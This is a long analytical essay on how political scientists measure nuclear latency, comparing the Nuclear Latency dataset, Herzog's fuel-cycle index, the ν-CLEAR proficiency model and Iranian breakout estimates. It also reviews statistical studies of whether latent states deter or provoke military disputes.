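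The last variable is whether a plant has owners in more than one country. Only 20 do, and 16 of those are in Europe or belong to Urenco, a fuel company owned by the British and Dutch governments and German utilities. Each row is assigned to a single country, so a jointly owned plant counts toward only one state's capacity. This is reasonable for measuring breakout, since the government with the plant on its territory is best placed to seize it. But the other owners may have much of the same knowledge, so a researcher studying expertise could credit all of them.

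### The pattern over time

The number of plants in operation rose steadily during the Cold War and peaked in 1987, when 22 countries ran 99 plants. It fell sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, as Russia and the United States dismantled much of their weapons industries. The number of countries with plants, however, has been fairly constant since the early 1970s.

The drop in plants is weak evidence about latency, because much of it took place in two countries that already had thousands of warheads. To study latent states with the dataset, a researcher has to exclude each nuclear power from the year it built its first weapons onward, as Fuhrmann and Tkach do when they test whether latent states face fewer military disputes.

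### Stockpiles and weapons work

No column in the dataset records how much enriched uranium or separated plutonium a state holds, so it does not include South Africa's highly enriched uranium, for example. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in breakout time, because a state can close its last plant and keep the material. It would then disappear from a count of working plants while remaining close to a bomb.

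The dataset also leaves out work on the weapon itself, with no variables for bomb design, explosives testing or missiles. Fuhrmann covers these subjects in his 2024 book, but as a technical discussion. In *Matthew Fuhrmann's "Influence without Arms"* (2024), a short post about page 99 of the book, he describes going through different bomb designs and the problem of making a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. He does this to estimate how long a country with a large nuclear energy programme, such as Japan, would need to build a weapon after a political decision to do so.

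An estimate like that depends on details that a coder could not easily collect for every state since 1939. Governments can hide weapons design more easily than large plants, and much of the evidence would come from intelligence reports that other researchers cannot check. Leaving out weapons design keeps the dataset verifiable, but it also makes two states with identical plants look equally close to a bomb, even if one has already tested the non-nuclear parts of a weapon.

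### Versions since 2015

The dataset has grown from the 241 plants reported in the article to 253 rows in version 1.2. Wolfram Research hosts a public-domain copy, titled *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), which also has 253 rows. Its description calls all 253 "capable of nuclear enrichment", which is wrong because many of them reprocess spent fuel.

The R script uses version 1.2 of the data, downloaded from Fuhrmann's website in January 2020. The codebook's file name is dated 15 December 2015, later than the article, so the codebook is the better guide to the file, though the article better explains the reasons for the rules. A study that uses the data should state the version. Otherwise, a reader who finds 253 plants instead of the article's 241 cannot tell whether the difference is an error.

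In the December 2024 talk where he gave the count of 33 states, Fuhrmann said there were about 250 sites. By "sites" he probably meant plants, since the number is close to the dataset's 253 rows. He said the database took many years of work with research assistants and with nuclear engineers at Texas A&M University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

The 2024 book covers the same period as the original article, 1939 to 2012, according to Lodgaard's review in the *Journal of Peace Research*. Anyone who wants to study the effects of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, or anything since, has to code the later years first.

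### Yugoslavia and the user's threshold

Fuhrmann and Tkach count any state with at least one working plant as able to build nuclear weapons, and they acknowledge that some readers will find this a strong assumption. Their example is Yugoslavia, whose plants could produce only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory. Under this broad rule, Yugoslavia counts as latent just as Japan does.

Totals of latent state-years can be odd because a country can score highly by keeping a small laboratory open for a long time. In version 1.2, Australia has 28 latent state-years from two laboratory plants, one with centrifuges from 1972 to 1983 and one with lasers from 1992 to 2007. Argentina has 14 and Belgium has nine, although both ran a pilot plant and Australia did not.

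Fuhrmann and Tkach reply that users can set their own threshold. They can exclude laboratories, count only commercial plants, or use the number of plants as a measure of scale. Excluding laboratories removes Algeria and Australia, leaves Argentina with only the eight years from 1987 to 1994, and does not change Belgium. Users could not make these adjustments to an index that gave each state a single score. The reply works well for the variables the dataset records, but these do not include stockpiles or annual output, so users cannot set thresholds for them.

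*Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) uses such distinctions to study when the United States makes cooperative overtures to states with ENR plants. It found a significant correlation between these overtures and laboratory-scale plants that were in the open. In an earlier summary of this research, Whitlark and Mehta gave the example of Japan, which received considerable American military and economic assistance after 1972 while running an open civilian programme. If the dataset had excluded every laboratory as too small to matter, it would have lacked the plants on which the 2022 result depends.

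Excluding laboratories on technical grounds would remove Yugoslavia, one of the clearest cases of a government trying to use latency as a deterrent. General Kukoč's warning in 1977 rested partly on the country's small reprocessing plant at Vinca, which *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes.

Fuhrmann's book now divides states by their level of latency. As Lodgaard reports, a state has partial latency if it can make only gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, and full latency if it can make enough for at least one bomb. Thirteen countries reached only partial latency, ten reached full latency without building weapons, and another ten built them. These levels are closer to what most people want to know than the three size classes are, because they refer to an amount of material. They are also harder to code, because the coder has to judge whether a pilot plant could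 have produced enough for a bomb, and the public file has no output figures to check that judgment against.

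## Turning plants into a score for a state

To compare states, a researcher has to reduce each state's list of plants to one value per year. The rule used to do this can change how the states rank. For example, Iran ranks above Japan if the researcher counts the plants each has built, but below Japan if large plants and long experience earn extra points.

### Codes, counts and thresholds

The simplest rule scores a state 1 in any year when it has at least one working ENR plant, and 0 otherwise. This assumes that the first plant is the step that matters and that later growth changes little. The rule works well for long periods with patchy records, because the coder only needs to know whether a plant was running. It also suits some theories, such as the idea that rivals become alarmed when a state opens its first plant.

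Herzog (2020) objects in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* that a state can have a plant without mastering the technology. Iraq and Libya both count as latent under this rule, but neither managed to build a bomb.

A yes-or-no code also hides any effect that rises and then falls as latency increases. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that states using the threat of proliferation to win concessions from Washington do best in a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. If this is right, the code gives the same value to states in the sweet spot and states that have passed it.

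Counting plants keeps more information, but it assumes that each plant adds the same capacity. The count is most useful when the number of plants itself matters. For example, an attacker who wants to end a programme with air strikes has to find and destroy every plant.

A researcher can also count only pilot and commercial plants, on the assumption that a laboratory does not bring a state meaningfully closer to a bomb. In *Reactive Latency*, a Duke University thesis on whether latency spreads between neighbours, McKinney (2019) estimated separate models for states whose neighbours had laboratory, pilot or commercial plants. States with a neighbour that had a commercial plant were more likely to become latent themselves, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Running all three models shows whether a finding depends on the cut-off. It also gives the researcher three chances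 to find an effect, so a single result just short of significance is weak evidence.

### Herzog's index and the danger zone

Herzog's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Index scores a state's whole civilian nuclear programme from 0 to 10. He chose the weight for each technology himself, so the index is only as good as his judgement of how much each one matters.

Six of the index's eight components are stages in making and handling nuclear material: uranium mining and milling, conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, heavy water production and reprocessing. (Heavy water lets some reactors run on natural uranium.) For each stage, a state gets 1 point for research or a facility under construction, 2 for a laboratory, 5 for a pilot plant and 8 for a commercial one. Years of operation can add up to two points, one after five years and another after ten. Only the most advanced facility at each stage counts.

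The other two components are research reactors and power reactors. A state gets a point for each reactor, up to ten, and another for every three years of operating experience. Herzog then gives enrichment and reprocessing double weight:

Index = 0.2 × (enrichment + reprocessing) + 0.1 × (sum of the other six)

Belgium, Argentina and Australia each had one working ENR plant in 1973, so a yes-or-no code and a simple count both treat them as equal. Belgium's pilot reprocessing plant had run for seven years, which earns 6 points and adds 1.2 to its index. Argentina's laboratory had run for five years and adds 0.6. Australia's centrifuge laboratory was a year old and adds 0.4. This ranking makes more sense than adding up latent years, which puts Australia first.

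Herzog calculated the index for 14 countries at dates that mattered in their nuclear history. These are the main results.

| Country and year | Index | Nuclear position at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syria, 2007 | 0.8 | Israel bombed its reactor site |
| Libya, 2003 | 2.4 | Gave up its weapons programme |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3.4 | War and inspections ended its programme |
| South Africa, 1982 | 4.4 | Had two assembled devices |
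| North Korea, 2006 | 5.5 | First test |
| Israel, 1979 | 5.7 | Suspected test |
| India, 1974 | 6.5 | First test |
| Pakistan, 1990 | 6.5 | US president stopped certifying that it had no bomb |
| Brazil, 1998 | 6.6 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Argentina, 1995 | 7.2 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Herzog calls the range from 4.4 to 6.5 the proliferation "danger zone". States below it have generally been unable to build a bomb even when they tried. States inside it can build one, and their programmes make little commercial sense at that size, which may be a sign of what their governments want. States above the zone have already passed up many chances to build weapons. If they built them, they would probably lose access to the international market for nuclear fuel and equipment, on which they depend. Herzog expects this restraint to last only if the norm against proliferation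 stays strong and states keep their nuclear-armed protectors.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The edges of the zone are the lowest and highest scores of five states at about the time they first became able to test. Brazil scores 0.1 above the zone, and a single extra reactor can add that much. Herzog also picked the countries and years by hand, so his data cannot show how many states spent decades in the zone without building a weapon, which a risk estimate would need. He presents his risk curve only as an illustration.

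Herzog's policy advice depends on a stronger claim, that mastering the fuel cycle makes a state more restrained. He suggests, while calling the idea controversial, that other countries might help Iran through the danger zone, and that larger plants might make South Korea less of a risk. But the states at the top of the scale may lack weapons because they never much wanted them, and the states that did want them may have built them before getting that far. In that case, moving Iran up the scale would increase its capacity without changing how much it wants weapons.

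Adding components together also creates the same problem as in the industrial indices. A state with full marks for everything except enrichment and reprocessing would score 6, well inside the danger zone, even though it had no plant that could make fissile material. Herzog accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be exceptionally rare. He also accepts that a state with a small programme built only for weapons could score very low, though he expects inspections to make such a programme hard to hide.

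### ν-CLEAR: estimating the weights

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, set the weights with a latent-variable model, which estimates an unobserved trait from several imperfect signs of it. They call this trait nuclear proficiency. "Latent" here means unobserved and is unrelated to nuclear latency. They argue that earlier measures treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore measurement error.

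Their public data cover 8,086 state-years with sixteen yes-or-no indicators. Seven correspond to the parts of Jo and Gartzke's index, such as uranium and electricity. The other nine cover heavy-water reactors, other reactors, enrichment, reprocessing, submarines, and whether the state had explored, pursued, tested or possessed nuclear weapons.

The early American rows add a yes for exploring weapons in 1939, for enrichment in 1941, for pursuing weapons in 1942 and for reprocessing in 1943. Nuclear engineering is still a no that year, presumably because the column follows Jo and Gartzke's rule requiring three years' experience with a reactor. A simple total would therefore score the United States a point lower, as if the Manhattan Project had no nuclear engineers. An indicator that makes mistakes like this should have less weight.

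Smith and Spaniel's model comes from item-response theory, which psychologists use to score tests. An examiner sees which questions each student answered correctly and infers the student's ability. Some questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong students from weak ones. Here the states are the students and the sixteen indicators are the questions. In its standard form, the model is:

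P(state i shows indicator j in year t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢₜ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢₜ is the state's proficiency in that year and bⱼ is the indicator's difficulty, the level of proficiency at which a state has an even chance of showing it. The discrimination, aⱼ, is how sharply that chance rises with proficiency. An indicator can be difficult and still discriminate poorly if the few states that show it are not much more proficient than the rest.

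Suppose an indicator has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A state with a proficiency of 2 then has an 88 per cent chance of showing it, and a state with a proficiency of 0 has a 12 per cent chance. The more proficient state is about seven times as likely to show the indicator, so seeing it is strong evidence of the higher proficiency. If the discrimination is only 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 per cent, and the indicator is noisy, which makes it much weaker evidence.

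Nobody knows these values in advance, so the model has to estimate them together. Smith and Spaniel use Bayesian estimation, which starts with a rough range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data. If states that enrich uranium also tend to show most of the other indicators, enrichment gets a high discrimination. An indicator gets a low discrimination if it is almost as common among states with few other signs of proficiency as among states with many.

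The result for each state-year is a range of possible values, each with a probability, which a researcher can summarize as a best estimate and an interval. If the intervals for two states overlap heavily, the data do not justify ranking one above the other. An index that gives only a single score, such as 5 for one state and 6 for another, does not show this uncertainty.

Researchers can also carry this uncertainty into later tests by drawing one possible score for every state-year, running the regression, and repeating the process many times with new draws. The final margin of error then includes error in the scores as well as ordinary sampling error. Smith and Spaniel showed how to do this by re-estimating existing results with their measure. In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), Spaniel used the scores to study whether nuclear proficiency makes opponents in a dispute more likely to comply,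 and whether this effect might rise and then fall.

Alyssa Martinec's slide summary of the ν-CLEAR article lists weapons exploration, reprocessing and power plants as relatively noisy indicators. The noise is least surprising for power plants, since a state can buy a reactor abroad and rely on foreign engineers. Exploration may be noisy because a government can commission a study of the bomb without much of a nuclear industry.

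Reprocessing matters more, because it is one of only two activities that the Nuclear Latency dataset records, and Herzog gives it double weight. In this model, an indicator is noisy if it correlates only weakly with the others. Reprocessing may be noisy because some states ran small laboratories early on and went no further, while some advanced states never reprocessed at all. But a large reprocessing plant can supply plutonium for bombs even if reprocessing correlates poorly with steel or submarines. The item-response weights measure how informative each indicator is about general proficiency, but a breakout index would need to weight a plant by how much it shortens the path to a weapon.

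The model also does not fully solve the problem of Trinidad and North Korea. In the logistic form above, states with complete records rank by the sum of their indicators, each weighted by its discrimination. Jo and Gartzke's method is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Better weights can reduce the credit for a television factory, but enough other indicators can still make up for a missing enrichment plant.

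Martinec points out that the model does not explicitly account for change over time or for dependence among activities. It therefore estimates a state's score for 1990 without using the state's 1989 data, even though engineers rarely lose their skills in a year. Dependence is probably the more serious problem. The four American entries between 1939 and 1943 all came from one effort to build a bomb, but the model treats them as four separate pieces of evidence of proficiency, so its intervals are likely to be too narrow.

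Three of the indicators (exploring, pursuing and possessing weapons) depend on what a government wants as well as what it can do. That is reasonable for a general measure of nuclear experience, but a researcher cannot safely use the score to explain why states pursue weapons, because pursuit is already part of the score. The indicators are also all yes or no, so the one for reprocessing does not distinguish a small plant from a large one. A proficiency score also has no natural unit, so nobody can convert it into months of warning.

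### Three states under each rule

Yugoslavia, Japan and Iran had very different nuclear programmes. The table shows Yugoslavia in 1977, when General Kukoč gave his warning, and Japan and Iran in 2012, the last year in the Nuclear Latency dataset. No single year suits all three because Yugoslavia broke up before Iran built its main enrichment plants.

| Rule | Yugoslavia, 1977 | Japan, 2012 | Iran, 2012 | Order |
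| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any working plant | 1 | 1 | 1 | All equal |
| Plants built so far | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 10 | 10 or more | Iran first |
| Any working pilot or commercial plant | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yugoslavia last |
| Herzog's index (Japan and Iran in 2019) | At most 0.8 from its reprocessing laboratory | Above the danger zone | In the danger zone | Japan, Iran, Yugoslavia |
| Breakout time | No published estimate | None, if its separated plutonium counts | Two to three months | Japan, Iran, Yugoslavia |

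Yugoslavia's place in the last two rows is an inference because Herzog did not score it. With a few reactors and a reprocessing laboratory, it would score well below the other two countries. Its breakout time would be the longest because it would first have needed a bigger plant.

Iran ranks first in the count partly because of the rule about moved equipment, and Japan's breakout time is also misleading. It is zero by the usual definition, because Japan already holds enough separated plutonium for a bomb, but Japan would still have to build the weapon. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's 1999 estimate that Japan would need up to a year to build a crude device is more informative.

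ν-CLEAR is not in the table because nobody can work out an item-response score from three states alone. The weights depend on the records of every state in the data. Iran's past pursuit of a bomb would tend to raise its score relative to Japan's, which has little to do with how fast either could build one now.

The yes-or-no code may be good enough for a study of whether latency frightened Yugoslavia's neighbours in 1977, since Yugoslavia was openly using its programme as a threat. A government that wants to know how much warning it would get needs a measure closer to the one in the last row.

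### What the code misses in Iran

Iran had working enrichment plants from 2013 to 2024, so a yes-or-no code would give it a 1 every year, even though its breakout time rose from a few months to about a year and then fell to a week or two.

In simplified form, breakout time is the enrichment work remaining divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a month. A larger or more enriched stock reduces the work remaining, and more or better centrifuges increase the work done each month. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that reaching 20 per cent enrichment takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium. A state with enough material at that level could therefore finish in roughly a tenth of the time the same centrifuges would need starting from natural uranium.

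The association, a Washington research group, published several estimates along with the stocks and centrifuges it based them on. Later figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, and from KEYT, an American broadcaster that reported testimony by the Pentagon official Colin Kahl. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* dates the start of Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium to April 2021.

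| Date | Iran's stock and centrifuges | Breakout time | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 2013 interim deal | About 200 kg of gas at 20 per cent; over 10,000 first-generation centrifuges | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| Under the 2015 deal | At most 300 kg of gas at 3.67 per cent; 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
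| June 2020 | 1,088 kg of uranium at 2–4.5 per cent; over 6,100 first-generation centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | Stock now included uranium at 60 per cent | As little as 1 week | State Department official, in the Congressional Research Service briefing |
| 2023 | Stock still included uranium at 60 per cent | About 12 days | Kahl, reported by KEYT |

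In November 2024, US intelligence reported that Iran had enough uranium for more than a dozen weapons if it were enriched further. In May 2025, the month before Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

Scores under most of the other rules would not have reflected these changes either. The 2015 deal cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges producing it, but Iran kept its main enrichment plant running, so a count of working plants could have changed little. Under Herzog's rules, the plant would have kept its points and might have earned another for experience.

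The estimates are not a consistent series. The 2023 estimate is longer than the 2022 one, even though Iran had not returned to the deal's limits. Probably "as little as one week" was a minimum and 12 days was a central estimate, or the two officials made different assumptions about the centrifuges. The difference between one week and 12 days therefore means very little, but the fall from a year to under two weeks is too large to explain this way.

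None of these figures includes weaponization, because the calculation ends when a state has enough uranium gas for one bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains.

American officials estimated that weaponization would take Iran about a year, both when the 2015 deal was concluded and in April 2022. In 2015 they assumed that Iran could do this work while it was still enriching, so the total time was that of the slower task. On that assumption, Iran was about a year from a bomb on both dates, although its breakout time had fallen from twelve months to one week. An earlier Congressional Research Service report also estimated that Iran was up to a year from a weapon before the deal, when producing the material would have taken two to three months.

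Not everyone agreed that Iran would need a year to produce a weapon. Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that it would take "several months", but he did not explain his assumptions. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the total at about two years, including six months for the fissile material.

The shorter breakout time still mattered. Enrichment at known plants is the part of the work that inspectors can see most easily. If Iran could produce the material in a week, other governments might have had almost no time to act between discovering a breakout and losing track of the uranium.

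### Why no dataset has breakout times for every state

The Arms Control Association says that every country has a breakout time, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for each one. One reason is that the calculation requires knowing how much uranium a state holds and at what enrichment, what types of centrifuge it has, how it has connected them, and how well they work. For Iran, the IAEA reported on much of this for more than a decade. The United States also had a set of Iran's first-generation centrifuges to test its assumptions on, according to a 2015 *New York Times* report that the association cites. Iran's advanced centrifuges were harder to assess, and few if any other states have had their equipment described so fully in public.

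Analysts also have to guess how quickly a state could rearrange its centrifuges, how many would break, whether it could install more, and how much material it would waste. A worst-case estimate for one country and a moderate one for another would not be comparable, even if both were sound.

The Iranian figures also leave out secret plants, although the US government long thought Iran more likely to use those than its declared ones. The Congressional Research Service, which reports this view, says that breakout does not accurately measure Iran's nuclear weapons capability. A table of stocks and machines omits Iran's experience with better centrifuges, which the Service says would have kept breakout time below a year even if Iran had returned to the deal's limits.

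Other states would need a different calculation. Japan's would have to cover plutonium, and sources disagree about how much one bomb takes. The Arms Control Association uses four kilograms, while Herzog cites an IAEA figure of eight. For a state without plants, building them would take nearly all the time, and past programmes are a poor basis for estimating how long that takes.

Governments also had a particular reason to estimate Iran's breakout time. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time had been "a useful metric to help quantify" American aims in the negotiations, and had helped in "selling it politically". No similar negotiation has required anyone to publish a breakout time for the Netherlands.

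A dataset could avoid some of these problems by publishing the inputs instead. It could record each state's stock, enrichment level and annual capacity where reliable figures exist, and mark the rest as unknown. Users could then calculate breakout times under their own assumptions and see which states have too little data for an estimate.

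## Testing whether latency deters or provokes

Fuhrmann and Tkach used their dataset to test whether other states start fewer military disputes with latent states. They added latency to the model from Gartzke and Jo's 2009 statistical study of nuclear weapons and conflict, then reran it.

Each row of their data is a directed dyad-year, an ordered pair of states in one year, with one state as the possible challenger and the other as the possible target. Iraq as a challenger to Iran and Iran as a challenger to Iraq are separate rows for 1980. A world of 150 states produces 22,350 rows a year, and the data run from 1945 to 2000.

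For each row, they recorded whether the challenger started a militarized interstate dispute with the target. The Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of conflicts, uses this term for any event in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another, from a verbal threat to an invasion. Most pairs of states have no such disputes in a given year.

A state counted as latent in this test if it had a working ENR plant of any size and no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach used a probit regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event from several variables. This let them compare latent targets with other targets while holding constant the model's other variables, such as distance and rivalry.

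Latent targets were nearly 40 per cent less likely to face a dispute, and latent challengers were 77 per cent more likely to start one. Fuhrmann and Tkach then added a variable for active weapons programmes, because the model had treated Iraq in the 1980s and the Netherlands as equally latent. Latent targets still faced significantly fewer disputes, but the effect for latent challengers was no longer statistically significant. States with weapons programmes started more disputes than others but were not targeted significantly more or less often.

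The data cannot cleanly separate the effect of weapons programmes on a state's aggression from the effect of latency. Whitlark and Mehta count 22 latent states that never acquired nuclear weapons, and 17 of those had a weapons programme at some point. When two characteristics often occur together, a model that includes both gives an imprecise estimate of each one's effect.

A weapons programme may also be one way latency leads to conflict. Mattiacci and Jones found in 2016 that latency makes states more likely both to start a programme and to give one up. If having an enrichment plant makes a government more likely to start a weapons programme, and the programme makes it more aggressive, controlling for the programme removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

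Fuhrmann and Tkach called their findings "far from definitive" and said that they had shown a correlation, which might or might not be causal.

### Later tests

Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark concluded instead, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". To test deterrence, they looked at violent disputes and found no significant link between latency and being a target. Latent states did start more disputes. They were no better than other states at getting their way through threats, and the United States was more likely to impose economic sanctions on them.

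Iran kept its enrichment technology under the 2015 nuclear deal. Mehta and Whitlark thought that this latency was more likely to damage Iran's economy and military position than to help them, whereas some critics feared that it would give Iran a deterrent and more influence.

The United States has also cooperated with latent states, and Mattiacci and colleagues linked this cooperation to small plants built in the open. Whitlark and Mehta suggest that the United States may be trying to win such states over before they turn to weapons. If so, a government might benefit from building a plant openly. But the United States may simply have been cooperating with friends such as Japan that happened to have plants.

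Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom (2023) asked whether the effect of latency depends on who is in charge. Each observation in their data was one state in one year, up to 2004, and they measured latency with the Nuclear Latency dataset. They scored each leader's hawkishness, meaning a preference for military solutions, with an existing measure. Its designers had estimated it from evidence such as a leader's psychology, background and political ideology, using a latent-variable model similar to the one Smith and Spaniel used for nuclear proficiency.

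Among states without latency, hawkish leaders were more likely than dovish ones to start a dispute, though the difference was significant only at the 90 per cent level. Among latent states, the difference was not significant. Latency was associated with more disputes under both hawks and doves, but it had no significant effect on how often a state became a target under either kind of leader.

Jones and his colleagues conclude that latency blurs the distinction between hawks and doves. That may be right, but their estimates for latent states have wide margins of error. There are far fewer latent states than other states, so a real difference between hawks and doves in latent states could easily go undetected.

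A 2024 study went back to pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 to test whether personalist dictators, whom neither voters nor other members of the regime can restrain, were responsible for the extra aggression. It scored leaders' freedom from such restraint from 0 to 1, using eight yes-or-no questions. It found that latent states started more disputes, and that the effect was stronger under more personalist rule. The effect was significant only above a score of about 0.66, and then only at the 90 per cent level. Most regimes score close to 0 or 1, so there is little evidence about the middle of the range.

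This study also reports the underlying probabilities. For an average pair of states, latency raised the challenger's chance of starting a dispute in a given year from 0.015 per cent to 0.021 per cent, a rise of about 40 per cent. For a state with 149 possible targets, that would mean one new dispute about every 32 years instead of every 45. The true rates vary greatly between pairs, and a state with a hostile neighbour is far from average. For most pairs, though, even a large percentage change in risk makes very little practical difference.

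The table sets out what each study found about conflict.

| Study | Latent states as targets | Latent states as challengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Nearly 40 per cent less likely to face a dispute | 77 per cent more likely to start one, but not significant after controlling for weapons programmes |
| Mehta and Whitlark | No significant effect on violent disputes | More likely to start disputes |
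| Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom | No significant effect | More likely to start disputes, under hawks and doves alike |
| 2024 study of personalist regimes | Less likely to face a dispute | About 40 per cent more likely to start one |

The evidence that latent states start more disputes is more consistent than the evidence that they deter them. The two studies in the table that found deterrence share much of their data, because the 2024 study took its latency and dispute variables from Fuhrmann and Tkach. The 2024 result is therefore a useful check on Fuhrmann and Tkach's choice of model but hardly an independent finding. Spaniel's 2019 work, which the 2024 study cites as further evidence of deterrence, is more independent.

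### Why the results differ

These studies rely on nearly the same record of plants, so most of the disagreement must come from how the researchers used it.

One difference is whether a study examines pairs of states or single states. A researcher using pairs can account for the distance between two states, their alliance and their past disputes, which matters because most states never have a reason to fight each other. Jones and his colleagues used state-years, which record one state in one year and lack this detail. They had to describe each state's surroundings more generally, for example by recording whether it had any rival with latency or nuclear weapons. If they missed some of the danger latent states face, they could also have missed a deterrent effect.

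Analysing pairs of states makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Argentina was latent for 14 years. With 149 possible challengers a year, those years produce about 2,100 rows with a latent Argentina as the target, all of which depend on one laboratory and one pilot plant. Australia's two laboratories account for 21 latent years by 2000 and more than 3,000 rows. If few states challenge Australia, this will appear in the model as evidence of deterrence unless the other variables fully explain it.

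Researchers can allow for this by clustering, which treats certain rows as related and counts them as less evidence. Fuhrmann and Tkach clustered by ordered pair, so their model treated Brazil's behaviour toward Argentina in 1970 and in 1971 as related, but Brazil's behaviour and Chile's as separate evidence, even though both depended on the same Argentine plants. Jones and his colleagues clustered by country, which is stricter. That difference alone could make a significant result non-significant. Rerunning the 2015 model with clustering by target would show whether the 40 per cent reduction is still significant.

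Mehta and Whitlark's decision to count only violent disputes could also have affected their result. Leaving out threats and shows of force removes many minor incidents unrelated to nuclear plants, but it also leaves fewer events to study, so the estimates are less precise. The choice does not seem to explain everything, because Jones and his colleagues got similar results for starting disputes when they counted only violent ones.

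The choice of control variables may matter more. Jones and his colleagues recorded whether a nuclear power had stationed its weapons in a state. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how the United States placed tactical nuclear weapons in Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany early in the Cold War. All three later ran ENR plants, but an attacker would have had good reason to leave them alone even without the plants. If a model omitted this variable, its estimate of the plants' deterrent effect might include protection that came from American weapons.

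They also controlled for whether a state had a secret ENR plant and whether the IAEA had safeguards on any of its plants. These controls are harder to justify, because only a state with an ENR plant can meet either condition. With them included, the latency result describes a state whose plants are neither secret nor under safeguards, and few states without nuclear weapons have fitted that description for long.

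Coders also have to decide when a latent state becomes a nuclear power. India tested a device in 1974 but is generally thought to have had no usable weapons until the late 1980s. The choice of date determines whether India's disputes with Pakistan in the years between count as evidence about latency or about nuclear weapons. The 2024 study also coded a state as latent again if it gave up its weapons, which affects South Africa. Studies also differ on how many states have had nuclear weapons. Mattiacci and colleagues count thirteen, presumably because they include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons.

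Some of the disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Suppose one study finds that latency reduces disputes by 40 per cent, give or take 20 points, and another finds a reduction of 20 per cent, give or take 30. Only the first result is statistically significant, but both are consistent with any true reduction between 20 and 50 per cent. So Mehta and Whitlark's finding of no significant effect does not prove that the effect is zero.

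Research on why states seek nuclear weapons has had similar problems. Bell re-examined that literature in 2016 and found that many of its published correlates were sensitive to the choice of control variables and poorly predicted which states would seek the bomb. The latency studies use similar methods on a similarly small number of states, so a result that appears in only one model deserves little weight.

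### Fuhrmann's theory of restraint

Fuhrmann's 2024 book tries to explain why latency protects some states and endangers others.

He starts with three requirements for any deterrent threat. The defender must be able to impose costs, there must be some chance that it will, and the attacker must believe that it will avoid those costs if it holds back. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* traces the third requirement to Thomas Schelling. A threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person expects not to be shot for standing still.

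Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways a state without nuclear weapons could deter an opponent: by proliferation (a threat to build them), by delayed attack (a threat to build and use them) and by doubt (the opponent's fear that the state already has one).

Some governments have used their latency in this way fairly openly. Fuhrmann quotes an official in Japan's defence ministry who thought that Japan would begin building nuclear weapons if any North Korean missile hit its soil, even one without a nuclear warhead. Former Iranian president Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, attacking it would be foolhardy. In the early 2000s, before its first nuclear test, North Korea showed visiting Americans its plutonium plant and handed one of them, the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker, a glass jar of plutonium metal. Officials told the visitors, who had not seen any weapons,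 that they had now seen the country's deterrent.

Such threats involve delay and the risk of a preventive attack, and they can also be hard to believe. A defender that carried one out would face political and economic penalties for building a bomb and worse ones for using it.

Fuhrmann therefore sets three conditions for success, which he repeated in August 2026. The state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, which shortens the delay. The stakes must be high, because nobody will believe that a country would build nuclear weapons over a minor quarrel. The state must also show restraint by convincing others that it is content to stay without nuclear weapons.

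In a 2017 version of the argument, he had also said that latency deters only if the attacker does not expect an attack to make a bomb less likely. So a government that believes it can permanently destroy an enrichment plant may see the plant as a reason to attack, even if the plant's owner has shown restraint.

The conditions also conflict, because moving closer to a bomb makes a state's threat more credible but its promise of restraint harder to believe. Volpe's claim that moderate latency gives the most bargaining power depends on the same trade-off.

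The need for high stakes makes Mehta and Whitlark's result harder for Fuhrmann to explain. If latent deterrence works mainly when a state has a lot to lose, its effect should be easier to see in violent disputes than in minor threats, but Mehta and Whitlark found no significant effect on violent disputes. Fuhrmann could reply that they grouped restrained states with racing ones, which would hide a benefit for the restrained states.

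### The test on rivals

Fuhrmann tested the restraint condition on pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. The outcome in this test was the similarity of the two rivals' foreign policies rather than disputes. He used their votes at the United Nations to measure whether their policies moved closer together or further apart after one rival became latent.

He used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two rivals score 0.50 on a scale of voting similarity before one of them opens an ENR plant, and 0.58 a few years later. The plant may not have caused all of that rise, since votes across the world may have been converging. If comparable rivals without a new plant went from 0.50 to 0.54 over the same years, the method subtracts their rise of 0.04 from the first pair's 0.08. The remaining 0.04, or 8 per cent of the starting value, is the estimated effect of latency.

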